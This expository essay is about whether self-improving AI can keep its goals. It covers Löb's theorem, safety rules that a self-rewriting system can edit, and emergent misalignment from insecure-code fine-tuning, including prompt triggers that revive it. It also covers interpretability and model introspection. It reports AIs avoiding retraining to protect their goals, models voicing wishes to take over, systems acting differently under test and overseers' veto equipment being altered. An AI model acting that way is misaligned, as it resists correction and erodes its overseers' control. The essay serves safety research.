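Call the agent Parent. It reasons in a formal system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof, and it acts only if T proves that the action will achieve its goal. Parent is considering whether to build Child, which would search for proofs faster but would use the same system T, the same rule and the same goal. Building Child is also an action, so Parent needs a proof in T that it will achieve the goal. The obvious proof goes like this:

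1. Child acts only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. Parent can establish this from Child's code.
2. So for anything Child does, T proves that it achieves the goal.
3. So anything Child does achieves the goal.

The last step assumes that whatever T proves is true. Parent reasons in T, so T would have to prove this about itself. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules that out, because it shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P. Parent could still look for a separate proof that each of Child's actions achieves the goal, but it would then have to work out in advance what Child will do.

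The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as the quine. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". We can construct a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P".

1. If T proves S, then T proves "if T proves S, then P". Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves S. Putting these together, T proves P.
2. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out in T. So T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
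3. We supposed that T proves "if T proves P, then P". So T proves "if T proves S, then P".
4. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. By the first step, T proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that any system that proves its own proofs are always correct will also prove that 0 = 1, which makes it useless.

Anyone who trusts T from outside can see that Child is as trustworthy as Parent, so none of this means that Child is dangerous. Parent has the full text of Child and of itself, so the difficulty isn't that it understands itself only in part, and more self-knowledge of that kind wouldn't help. A Gödel machine would face the same obstacle if it tried to prove that all its successor's later rewrites would be useful merely because each would come with a proof.

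One way around this problem is for each successor to use a weaker system. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. But an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a line of only 100 successors, each able to prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve another like itself. Logicians have found constructions that avoid this limit. A participant in *seeking collaborators*, a LessWrong discussion of this research, had nevertheless lost interest in the logical approach, because results based on probability seemed strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious.

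*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes the probabilistic approach. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99.9 per cent confident in T's proofs without proving that they are all true. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would tile, but the paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It considers several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its present situation. Even without the obstacle from Löb's theorem, Parent still needs evidence that Child's judgement is good. If Child is 90 per cent sure that each of 1,000 plans will work, and only 400 do, Parent would be wrong to trust it.

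Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, addresses the related question of whether a system can trust its own future beliefs. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities day by day. They work like market prices, and no efficient trader who can lose only a limited amount can make an unlimited profit by betting against them. This implies that the algorithm eventually trusts its later probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent next year, it gives the statement at least about that probability today.

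This improves on a system that can't prove its own proofs are reliable, but it doesn't solve Parent's problem. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical. The trust extends to later stages of the same algorithm, but Child might have a different design. The result is also about beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about goals. Zhang and colleagues ask only for approximate trust in what a successor does within a fixed number of steps.

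### Safety rules that a system can rewrite

Zhang and colleagues argue that designers can't reliably avoid these difficulties by writing a safety rule into the program for every successor to inherit, because no such rule is secure if the system can rewrite any region of its own text. According to their corollary, some sequence of working programs leads to one without the rule. The evaluator can veto such changes, but the veto disappears once the system rewrites the evaluator's own code. They conclude that only something the program can't write to, such as separate hardware or an institution, can guarantee that the rule stays.

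The corollary rests on their theorem that such a program can reach every possible text. It shows only that the system could reach a program without the rule, which is much weaker than showing that it will. Suppose an evaluator works without error and rejects any edit to the safety rule or to the evaluator itself. Then the program will never remove the rule through its own loop, although every byte of the rule is technically editable. Similarly, someone may be able to empty a joint bank account at any time and never do it.

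In practice, evaluators do make errors. An edit to an apparently unrelated file might change how the evaluator reads its list of protected regions, causing it to allow edits it should have stopped. The corollary is useful because it shows that an internal rule is only as reliable as everything that protects it, all of which the program can alter.

Zhang and colleagues therefore want people to be able to veto each self-modification, with periodic outside audits. They also want the equipment that enforces the veto to be physically and administratively beyond the system's reach, and they say that developers and operators must not delegate their responsibility for it. They call this a "structural necessity" for any system near their introspection threshold. That overstates what the corollary proves, since keeping the equipment out of the system's reach guarantees only that the veto rule stays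 in place. The person with the veto may still approve a harmful change because its description is misleading or because there are too many requests to review carefully.

### Whether an AI would build a successor it cannot align

So far the question has been whether people or machines can make sure that a successor keeps the same goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turns the difficulty into a reason to expect less self-improvement. People worry about building AI that is more capable than they are, because its goals might conflict with theirs. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reason to worry about its successor, and would hold back until it could align the successor with its own goals. (Salib treats words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

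Salib gives two reasons why an AI may fail to preserve its goal simply by giving its successor the same one. First, if the goal refers to the AI itself, as in "maximise the paper clips that I make", a successor with the same goal becomes a rival. Second, a trained AI may not pursue the objective that its trainers rewarded. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key helped the AI earn rewards. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys at least partly for their own sake.

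An AI like this could pass its original objective on to a successor, but the successor might acquire a different goal from training on it. Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips came to value bending metal. A more capable successor, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. It would be better at the original objective but a failure by the first AI's standards. The first AI can't simply copy its love of bending into the successor, because that is spread across billions of parameters that it can't interpret. Here partial self-knowledge does seem to be the problem, since the AI knows which objective its trainers used but not which goal it acquired.

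Salib argues that how much self-improvement this would prevent depends on the order in which AI systems become able to improve themselves, to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, and to align one. An AI that could improve itself first would do so until it recognised the danger. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, because most people can follow the argument for it, while only a few can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AIs could improve themselves sooner, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

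The qualification about AIs having their way matters because a system doesn't decide whether to improve itself when a programmer sets up a loop that proposes, tests and installs changes. Salib excludes such systems from the argument but warns that they are dangerous. The argument also needs the AIs to resist competitive pressure, which people have not done. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate better by showing one another their code. But the code won't reveal much if their goals are encoded in parameters that nobody can interpret, and Salib concedes that this may be a hard problem.

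Even for an AI that does choose, the argument is much weaker when the AI can check the change. The modular agent that doubled its store of facts didn't retrain anything, so the change gave it no chance to learn a new goal. Likewise, an AI that has proved that a faster sorting routine gives the same results has little reason to refuse it. Salib similarly concedes that using faster hardware is a "relatively limited and low-risk" kind of self-improvement, though even this may not be harmless. A person who thought 1,000 times faster than everyone else would experience a one-minute remark as lasting almost 17 hours, and might well come to want different things.

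A change is easy to check when little else depends on it, and the length of the edit is a poor guide to this. Changing one character in a utility function, from a plus sign to a minus sign, makes the system pursue the opposite of its goal, while a 5,000-line replacement for a sorting routine may affect only speed. Retraining is usually hard to check because even narrow training can have broad effects on behaviour. Salib's argument therefore gives an AI that values its present goals a reason to avoid retraining itself, but no comparable reason to avoid a long series of changes that it can verify.

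### Assurance without proof

Engineers accept most changes without a proof, and many would say that statistical evidence is enough for goals too. Suppose a change that passes a set of tests still has a one in 1,000 chance of having damaged the system's goals. Over 1,000 such changes, if the risks are independent, the chance of damage at some point is 63 per cent. Keeping the total risk to about 1 per cent would require a risk of one in 100,000 for each change. To establish that figure from experience alone, someone would have to examine about 300,000 changes that had passed the tests and find no damage in any of them, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures. This difficulty is the best argument for proof, which can remove some of these risks entirely.

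The tests must also resemble the situations the system will meet, which the clinic's tests did not. A capable system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

Damage can often be undone, though the calculation treats it as permanent. If the clinic keeps the old scheduler and compares the records with a clock in the waiting room every Friday, it can restore the old version after a week of false figures. Taking small steps makes this easier, since fewer changes could have caused the fault. Restoring the old version works badly for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money abroad, or if the new version can interfere with the switch that restores the old one.

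Small changes can also add up to a large one unnoticed. Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation before deleting files, and its owners accept a new version as long as it asks no more than 1 per cent less often than the last. After 100 versions, it could be asking only 37 per cent as often as the original, even though every version passed the test. The owners can avoid this by also comparing each new version with the original, but this requires them to decide at the start which behaviour they want to keep.

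Another reply is to give up complete self-modification and prevent the system from editing some of its components, as the designers of both AERA and EURISKO did. In *seeking collaborators*, the same Alignment Forum discussion of tiling, a participant was more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. The system could still learn enough to become very powerful, but it couldn't change how it learns. The participant thought this might make it easier to prove, or at least to argue, that the system will have desirable properties. It would leave the system less room to improve, but that may be acceptable to anyone who mainly wants a safe and useful machine.

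A fixed component protects only what is inside it. Suppose the gigabyte machine's owners put the check that prevents it from overwriting users' files into read-only memory. To decide whether a file belongs to a user, the check calls a routine elsewhere in the program. The machine speeds up that routine and, by mistake, makes it classify any file that nobody has opened for a year as the machine's own. The check is unchanged, but it now lets the machine overwrite a user's old photographs. To prevent this, the owners would have to make the routine and everything else the check relies on read-only, or have a separate computer enforce the rule using its own list of users' files.

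## Whether one part can be judged and changed without the rest

The check on users' files failed because it relied on a routine that the machine could change. Whether an improver can work on one part of a system and ignore the rest depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. People who disagree about self-improvement often have different kinds of system in mind. Two short calculations show how much the difference matters.

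### Improving one variable at a time

Suppose a system has two settings, x and y, and its running cost is

f = x² + y² + xy

An improver tries to make f as low as possible by adjusting one setting at a time, always picking the best value given the other. Both settings, x and y, start at 2, where f is 12. With y at 2, the best x is −1, which lowers f to 3. With x at −1, the best y is 0.5, which lowers f to 0.75. Every further step divides f by four, so after ten steps it is about 0.00001. The improver gets this close to the lowest possible value, 0, without ever considering both settings together.

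The term xy is the interaction between the settings. If it were 1.9xy, working in parts would still succeed, but slowly. Each step after the first would remove only about 10 per cent of the remaining cost, so the improver would need 23 steps instead of two for every tenfold reduction.

Now suppose the cost is

f = |x + y| + 3|x − y|

where the bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. With both settings at 1, f is 2. Raising x to 1.1 gives 2.4, and lowering it to 0.9 gives 2.2. Every other change to x alone also makes things worse, and the same goes for y. But changing both settings to 0 brings the cost down to 0. An improver that keeps only the changes that help by themselves will stay at 2 forever. Two programs that exchange messages can be in the same position, since switching just one of them to a better message format stops them from communicating.

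Mathematicians call this method coordinate descent. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Shi, Tu and colleagues, 2016) gives a guarantee that the method reaches the lowest point of functions that are smooth and bowl-shaped, like the first one. The second function is bowl-shaped but has a sharp crease along the line where x equals y, and the improver gets stuck there.

The choice of parts matters too. If the improver adjusts the sum u = x + y and the difference v = x − y instead of x and y, the second cost becomes |u| + 3|v|, and setting u to 0 solves the problem in one step. Shi and colleagues rotate a similar function and show that coordinate descent gets stuck when the rotation is 45 degrees but not when it is 18.

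Adjusting one variable at a time can fail on a smooth function that isn't bowl-shaped. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015) describes a smooth function of three variables, found by the mathematician Michael Powell, on which adjusting the variables in a fixed order never converges. Small changes to the function remove the problem, and adjusting the variables in random order would probably get close to a solution within a few steps. So judging and changing one part at a time works well when the parts interact weakly, but can stall when they interact strongly. An improver that knows a little about the interactions can sometimes choose better parts.

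### What researchers can isolate inside a neural network

Simon's near-decomposable systems resemble the first function, but it is less clear which function a trained neural network resembles. Its obvious parts are its artificial neurons, but many of these respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

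For example, two neurons could represent three topics. Let French be the pattern (1, 0), meaning that the first neuron is at 1 and the second at 0. Let cooking be (−0.5, 0.87) and law be (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an engineer tries to remove cooking by switching off the second neuron. French is unaffected, but cooking and law both become (−0.5, 0), which makes them indistinguishable. The engineer would do better to remove the cooking pattern itself. As with the second function, the useful part to change is a combination of the obvious ones, in this case the two neurons. French and law would then each become about 13 per cent weaker but remain distinct.

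Researchers look for these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Many of the features match recognisable concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a related method in *Circuit Tracing* to build a replacement for some of a model's layers and trace how one feature activates another. When a model completed the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, they could trace paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the letters DAG.

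The replacement leaves a lot out. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next word or word fragment as the original only half the time, on a test that excluded the easiest cases. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features still left a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues call the part they cannot see "dark matter". Their method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Given a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Haiku correctly chose 1945, which was option B. The graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

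These figures don't measure how safe a particular edit would be. Researchers who can explain only half of a model may still understand it well enough to make a change that involves only that half. But the unexplained half may depend on the part they change, and the graph wouldn't show that dependence.

### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether locating something helps to change it. It used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model could state correctly. It located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 92 per cent. Adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" reduces this almost to zero. The method then restores the original activity in a few layers at a time and measures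 how far the probability recovers. The layers that restore it presumably carry the fact.

They then edited the weights of different layers, one at a time, to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers people usually edited, but edits to the usual layers still worked.

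Tracing may have predicted little partly because there was little variation to predict. On average, the edits moved the model more than 96 per cent of the way to the false answer at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5 per cent of the variation in results, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

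This result counts against the idea that understanding a part shows an improver where to change it, but it supports trial and error, since the edits worked without that knowledge. The experiment is old and covers only simple facts in small models. Hase and colleagues thought interpretability would probably help with editing in some cases.

They also scored side effects on similar facts. If someone edits a model to place Paris in another country, it should still place Marseille in France. Later work tests the effects on other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies the components that matter most for one task, called its circuit, and removes them. Performance on other tasks then falls about as much as it does when their own circuits are removed, because the circuits consist largely of the same layers. But a layer is a large part, and two tasks could use different features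 within it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also finds that the circuit identified for a task can change when researchers rephrase the prompts or draw a new batch of examples.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can change behavior that the examples don't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then produced praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and statements about wanting to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

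How often the effect appears depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rate as 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The secure-code control makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on code is harmful in itself, and the educational control suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters.

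*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in eight other fields, including law, car maintenance and personal finance. Correct advice didn't cause it. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model is given only a score for each of its answers and no examples of bad ones.

The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained versions of 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two models became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 10, the larger one, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 3.1 points worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code in one run, and 4.4 points worse in another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*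 (2026) finds a decline in all four of the models it tests, but these are large too. Smaller models can also become misaligned, at least when trained on other kinds of bad data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

The damage also came late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of its 40 training steps, before it showed any significant misalignment. The coding score alone would give an improver little reason to stop there. If it also monitored behaviour outside the coding task, it could stop in time to avoid the measured harm and still keep nearly all of the gain.

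### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. One of the 2.1 million features responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens its imitation of a villain because a villain is more likely to give such advice. This would also change the model's answers on other subjects.

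If this is right, narrow training changes a part that many behaviours share, and researchers can target that part directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a small set of persona-related directions from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to none, and the answers became more coherent. Removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. But removing the persona-related directions from the model's weight updates, instead of from its activity, made no difference. In this experiment, knowing which part mattered was useful but didn't settle how to intervene.

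The kind of edit also matters. Fine-tuning often means training a small addition to a model's weights. The rank of the addition is the number of independent directions in which it can change them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64, though the pattern did not hold in smaller models. A possible explanation for the drop is that an addition with very few directions can learn to write insecure code most easily by strengthening the shared persona, while a larger one can learn the narrow habit separately.

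Researchers still disagree about emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also saw models recover quickly with a little further training, but most of this recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Some internal signs that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment didn't reliably accompany it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason narrow data generalises so broadly "contested".

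### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal. Later results suggest that such repairs can be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as Python text, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent; for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2 per cent. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 good examples also looked well behaved until a prompt resembled the insecure code.

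In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after training on the educational version of the insecure code, was misaligned when the questions also mentioned an educational purpose. The original control therefore made this training look safer than it was. Stopping training early may also look safer than it is. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, Qwen3-235B, one of their two consistently affected models, did about as badly with early stopping as with full training.

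Partial observation did better than the standard tests in one respect. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found that training data with 5 per cent insecure code is enough to cause misalignment when the prompt asks for Python text. The feature may therefore have been detecting a real fault that the standard questions missed, but this is only suggestive because the two groups trained on different mixtures.

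### The code around the model

The scaffold is the ordinary code that gives a language model its tools, memory and working loop. Its parts are much easier to change separately than the model's, because programmers have written down what passes between them. Suppose one function takes a search phrase and returns a list of matching files. An agent can write a faster version, run both versions on 10,000 phrases and check that they return identical lists. If the new version returns a number instead of a list, the program will probably crash at once, which is much easier to notice than a slight change in the model's character.

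The weak point is where the scaffold meets the model. As in the fact store example, the model may rely on the order of the results even though no one has documented this. Prompts are also part of the scaffold, and the instruction that Dubiński and colleagues used to trigger misalignment only asked for answers in a certain format. An agent that added a similar line to its own prompt might reasonably think the change was cosmetic.

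### Training networks in separate parts

Training can make a network's parts easier to separate than they usually are. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each word or word fragment passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. These experts don't usually correspond to subjects. *EMO* (2026) describes a training method that makes all the text in a document use the same pool of experts. Groups of experts then specialise in subjects, and a small group still works well after the others are removed. The full model performs as well as an ordinary mixture of experts.

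In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues take models that have already had their basic training, train an expert for each field, and then combine the experts. They report that they can update one expert without making the model worse in the other fields, whereas further training of a whole model often damages its existing skills. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) puts a capability in a separate module, so that switching off the module removes the capability. A sample children's story written with the module off is still readable, but one story is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

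A network can also be divided by depth. In *Mixture of Training*, Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026) trained separate blocks of layers, each inside a frozen, pretrained framework, and joined them into a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It predicted text as well as a model trained in one piece, but the blocks had to process more text in total. The researchers describe this as a small-scale demonstration, not a general replacement for ordinary training.

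These results suggest that a system could make later improvements easier by building its successor out of separate modules, but they are better evidence about skills than about goals. A model's knowledge of chemistry can be kept separate from its knowledge of French, but its honesty presumably affects what it says about both, so giving each subject its own module doesn't put honesty in a separate module.

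### Comparing predictions with results

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers measured how well effects predicted from one part match the effects on the whole system. The two functions show two errors to look for, one in the size of the effect and one in its direction. In the first function, where the cost starts at 12, setting either x or y alone to 0 lowers it by 8. Adding these effects predicts that making both changes will lower the cost by 16, which is a third more than the actual fall of 12. In the second, where the cost starts at 2, each change alone raises it by 2. Adding these predicts a rise of 4, but making both changes lowers the cost by 2.

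For a neural network, an improver would study one part, propose an edit and predict how it will change the scores on a long list of other tasks and behaviours. Researchers would then make the edit and measure the changes. A fair comparison is with the lazy prediction that nothing else will change:

skill = 1 − (total error of the prediction / total error of predicting no change)

Suppose an edit lowers four other scores by 0, 1, 2 and 12 points, and the improver predicted falls of 1, 1, 2 and 8. Its errors add up to 5, while predicting no change would give errors of 15, so its skill is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. A perfect prediction would have a skill of 1, and one no better than predicting no change would have a skill of 0.

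Ameisen and colleagues used their graphs to predict how much deleting one feature would affect another. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects, where 1 would mean exactly the right order. The researchers also made the same changes in their replacement model and in the real model. The results were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers, and a model's behaviour depends on the output of its last layer.

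Predicting the effects of training is harder, because training changes many weights at once. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A fuller test could use measurements from the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. The benchmark pairs each harmful training set with a matching harmless one, and tracks ability, coherence and refusals separately.

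High skill on new kinds of edit, including on prompts that resemble the training data, would be strong evidence that an improver can judge a network's parts separately. If skill stayed near zero, the improver would have to test the whole network after every change to its weights, but could still work on much of the scaffold one function at a time.

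## How accurately language models observe themselves

To predict what an edit to a part will do, an improver first has to observe what the part does now. A rough observation can be enough, because correcting a fault by the observed amount helps whenever the error in the observation is smaller than the fault. Suppose the clinic's scheduler allows six minutes too little for every appointment. If it reports a shortfall of four minutes and adds four, appointments are only two minutes too short. If it reports ten and adds ten, they are four minutes too long, which is still better than six too short. Any reported shortfall between zero and twelve minutes leads to an improvement. A report of 15 makes the schedule worse, and so does a report that the scheduler allows two minutes too much.

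A system built around a language model can observe itself by reading its code and logs, by predicting how it would behave in some situation, or by reporting the model's internal states, which are patterns of activity in its network. A model introspects when its report of an internal state depends on that state. Much of the research is about whether models have privileged access to themselves, meaning they can find out things about themselves that an outsider with the same information could not.

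### Code and logs

A model reads the code and logs of its own scaffold the same way it reads anyone else's, so it is only as accurate about them as it is at reading code in general. Another model could also read the same files.

These files contain little information about what happens inside the network. A log may include the model's explanation of an answer, but the explanation can be false. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples from earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.64 and rounded down, the steps it reported matched its internal computation. When it added 36 and 59, it used many mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92, but it reported steps it hadn't used. An agent that relied on the second explanation to improve its arithmetic would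 look for faults in the wrong procedure.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that a model can know itself better than others know it. The researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their answer to a prompt, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the actual prompt and compared what it did with what it had predicted.

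Before any special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number and kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. On sets of prompts that neither had seen in training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. Likewise, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped after the first 10,000.

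The trained models also had some idea of how likely their answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. It should give "a" a 70 per cent chance of being the second letter. On a task of this kind, Binder and colleagues found that training Llama to predict itself reduced its average error from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. A different model trained to predict Llama had an average error of 21.3 points. Llama improved less on some other kinds of question.

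Another of their experiments bears more directly on self-improvement. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Its self-model had partly updated, though almost two in three of its predictions were still wrong. Even partial updating is useful, because a fixed self-model would be out of date after the first edit.

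Binder and colleagues suggest that the models briefly simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" might first work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would simulate only a single word, which is far less than reproducing a long computation step by step.

It would also explain why the method failed on longer answers. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. An agent predicting how it will handle a day's programming would have to predict features of much longer outputs than these.

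Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour on a question that matters for safety. After training, Llama predicted with 74.5 per cent accuracy whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers. GPT-4o, trained on the same task, was 76.5 per cent accurate.

### Models compared with their near-twins

A model may predict its own behaviour better than other models do without having any access to its own workings. A woman may be good at guessing what her identical twin will order in a restaurant because they have similar tastes, although she can't read her sister's mind. Similarly, Llama may generalise from examples of Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o does because Llama already tends to behave that way.

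Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured each model's grammatical preferences directly, by comparing the probabilities it gave to two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and also asked it which sentence was better. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than a near-twin's.

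On 294 pairs of sentences, after the researchers had removed the easiest ones, the correlation between one model's answers and another's probabilities rose with the similarity of the two models. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was no higher than this trend would predict, and it never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word in news articles, Wikipedia text, nonsense and random strings of words, gave the same result.

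This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. Song and colleagues gave their models no such training, and they accept that larger, closed models might do better. But their work leaves open whether Llama, after training, would still have an advantage over a nearly identical model trained on the same examples.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

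Knowing why a system makes its decisions is usually more useful for improving it than knowing what the second letter of its answer will be. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) fine-tuned models to give particular weights to different attributes when making decisions, then asked them to report those weights. For example, a model choosing flats might learn to give 40 points to low rent, 25 to floor space and 10 to a short journey to work. The models reported their weights accurately. Further fine-tuning made their reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over at least partly to other complex decisions, including ones they had not learned through fine-tuning.

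Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this study has strong controls, because the weights were randomly generated and the models couldn't infer them from the questions. But they note that a model may be recalling a fact about itself that it stored during fine-tuning, rather than observing the decision as it makes it. Either recall or observation would help an improver today, but a stored fact could become false if a later edit changed the weights without changing the model's description of them.

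Plunkett and colleagues' result is more useful for self-improvement than most of the others, because an improver can try to change a weight. If the flat-hunter's owner wants rent to count for 30 points, and the flat-hunter accurately reports that it counts for 40, the improver knows to lower the weight by 10 points.

### Temperature and a stricter definition

Researchers disagree about what should count as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan proposed a lightweight definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants, then used the sentence to judge whether its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low.

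Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report that he has a fever, but he hasn't introspected. They count a process as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

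They then repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, varying the instructions as well as the temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, even when it was low, and a low temperature when asked for a factual one. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used to generate sentences written by themselves and by other models. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and a model judging its own sentence did no better than a different model that saw the same sentence and prompt.

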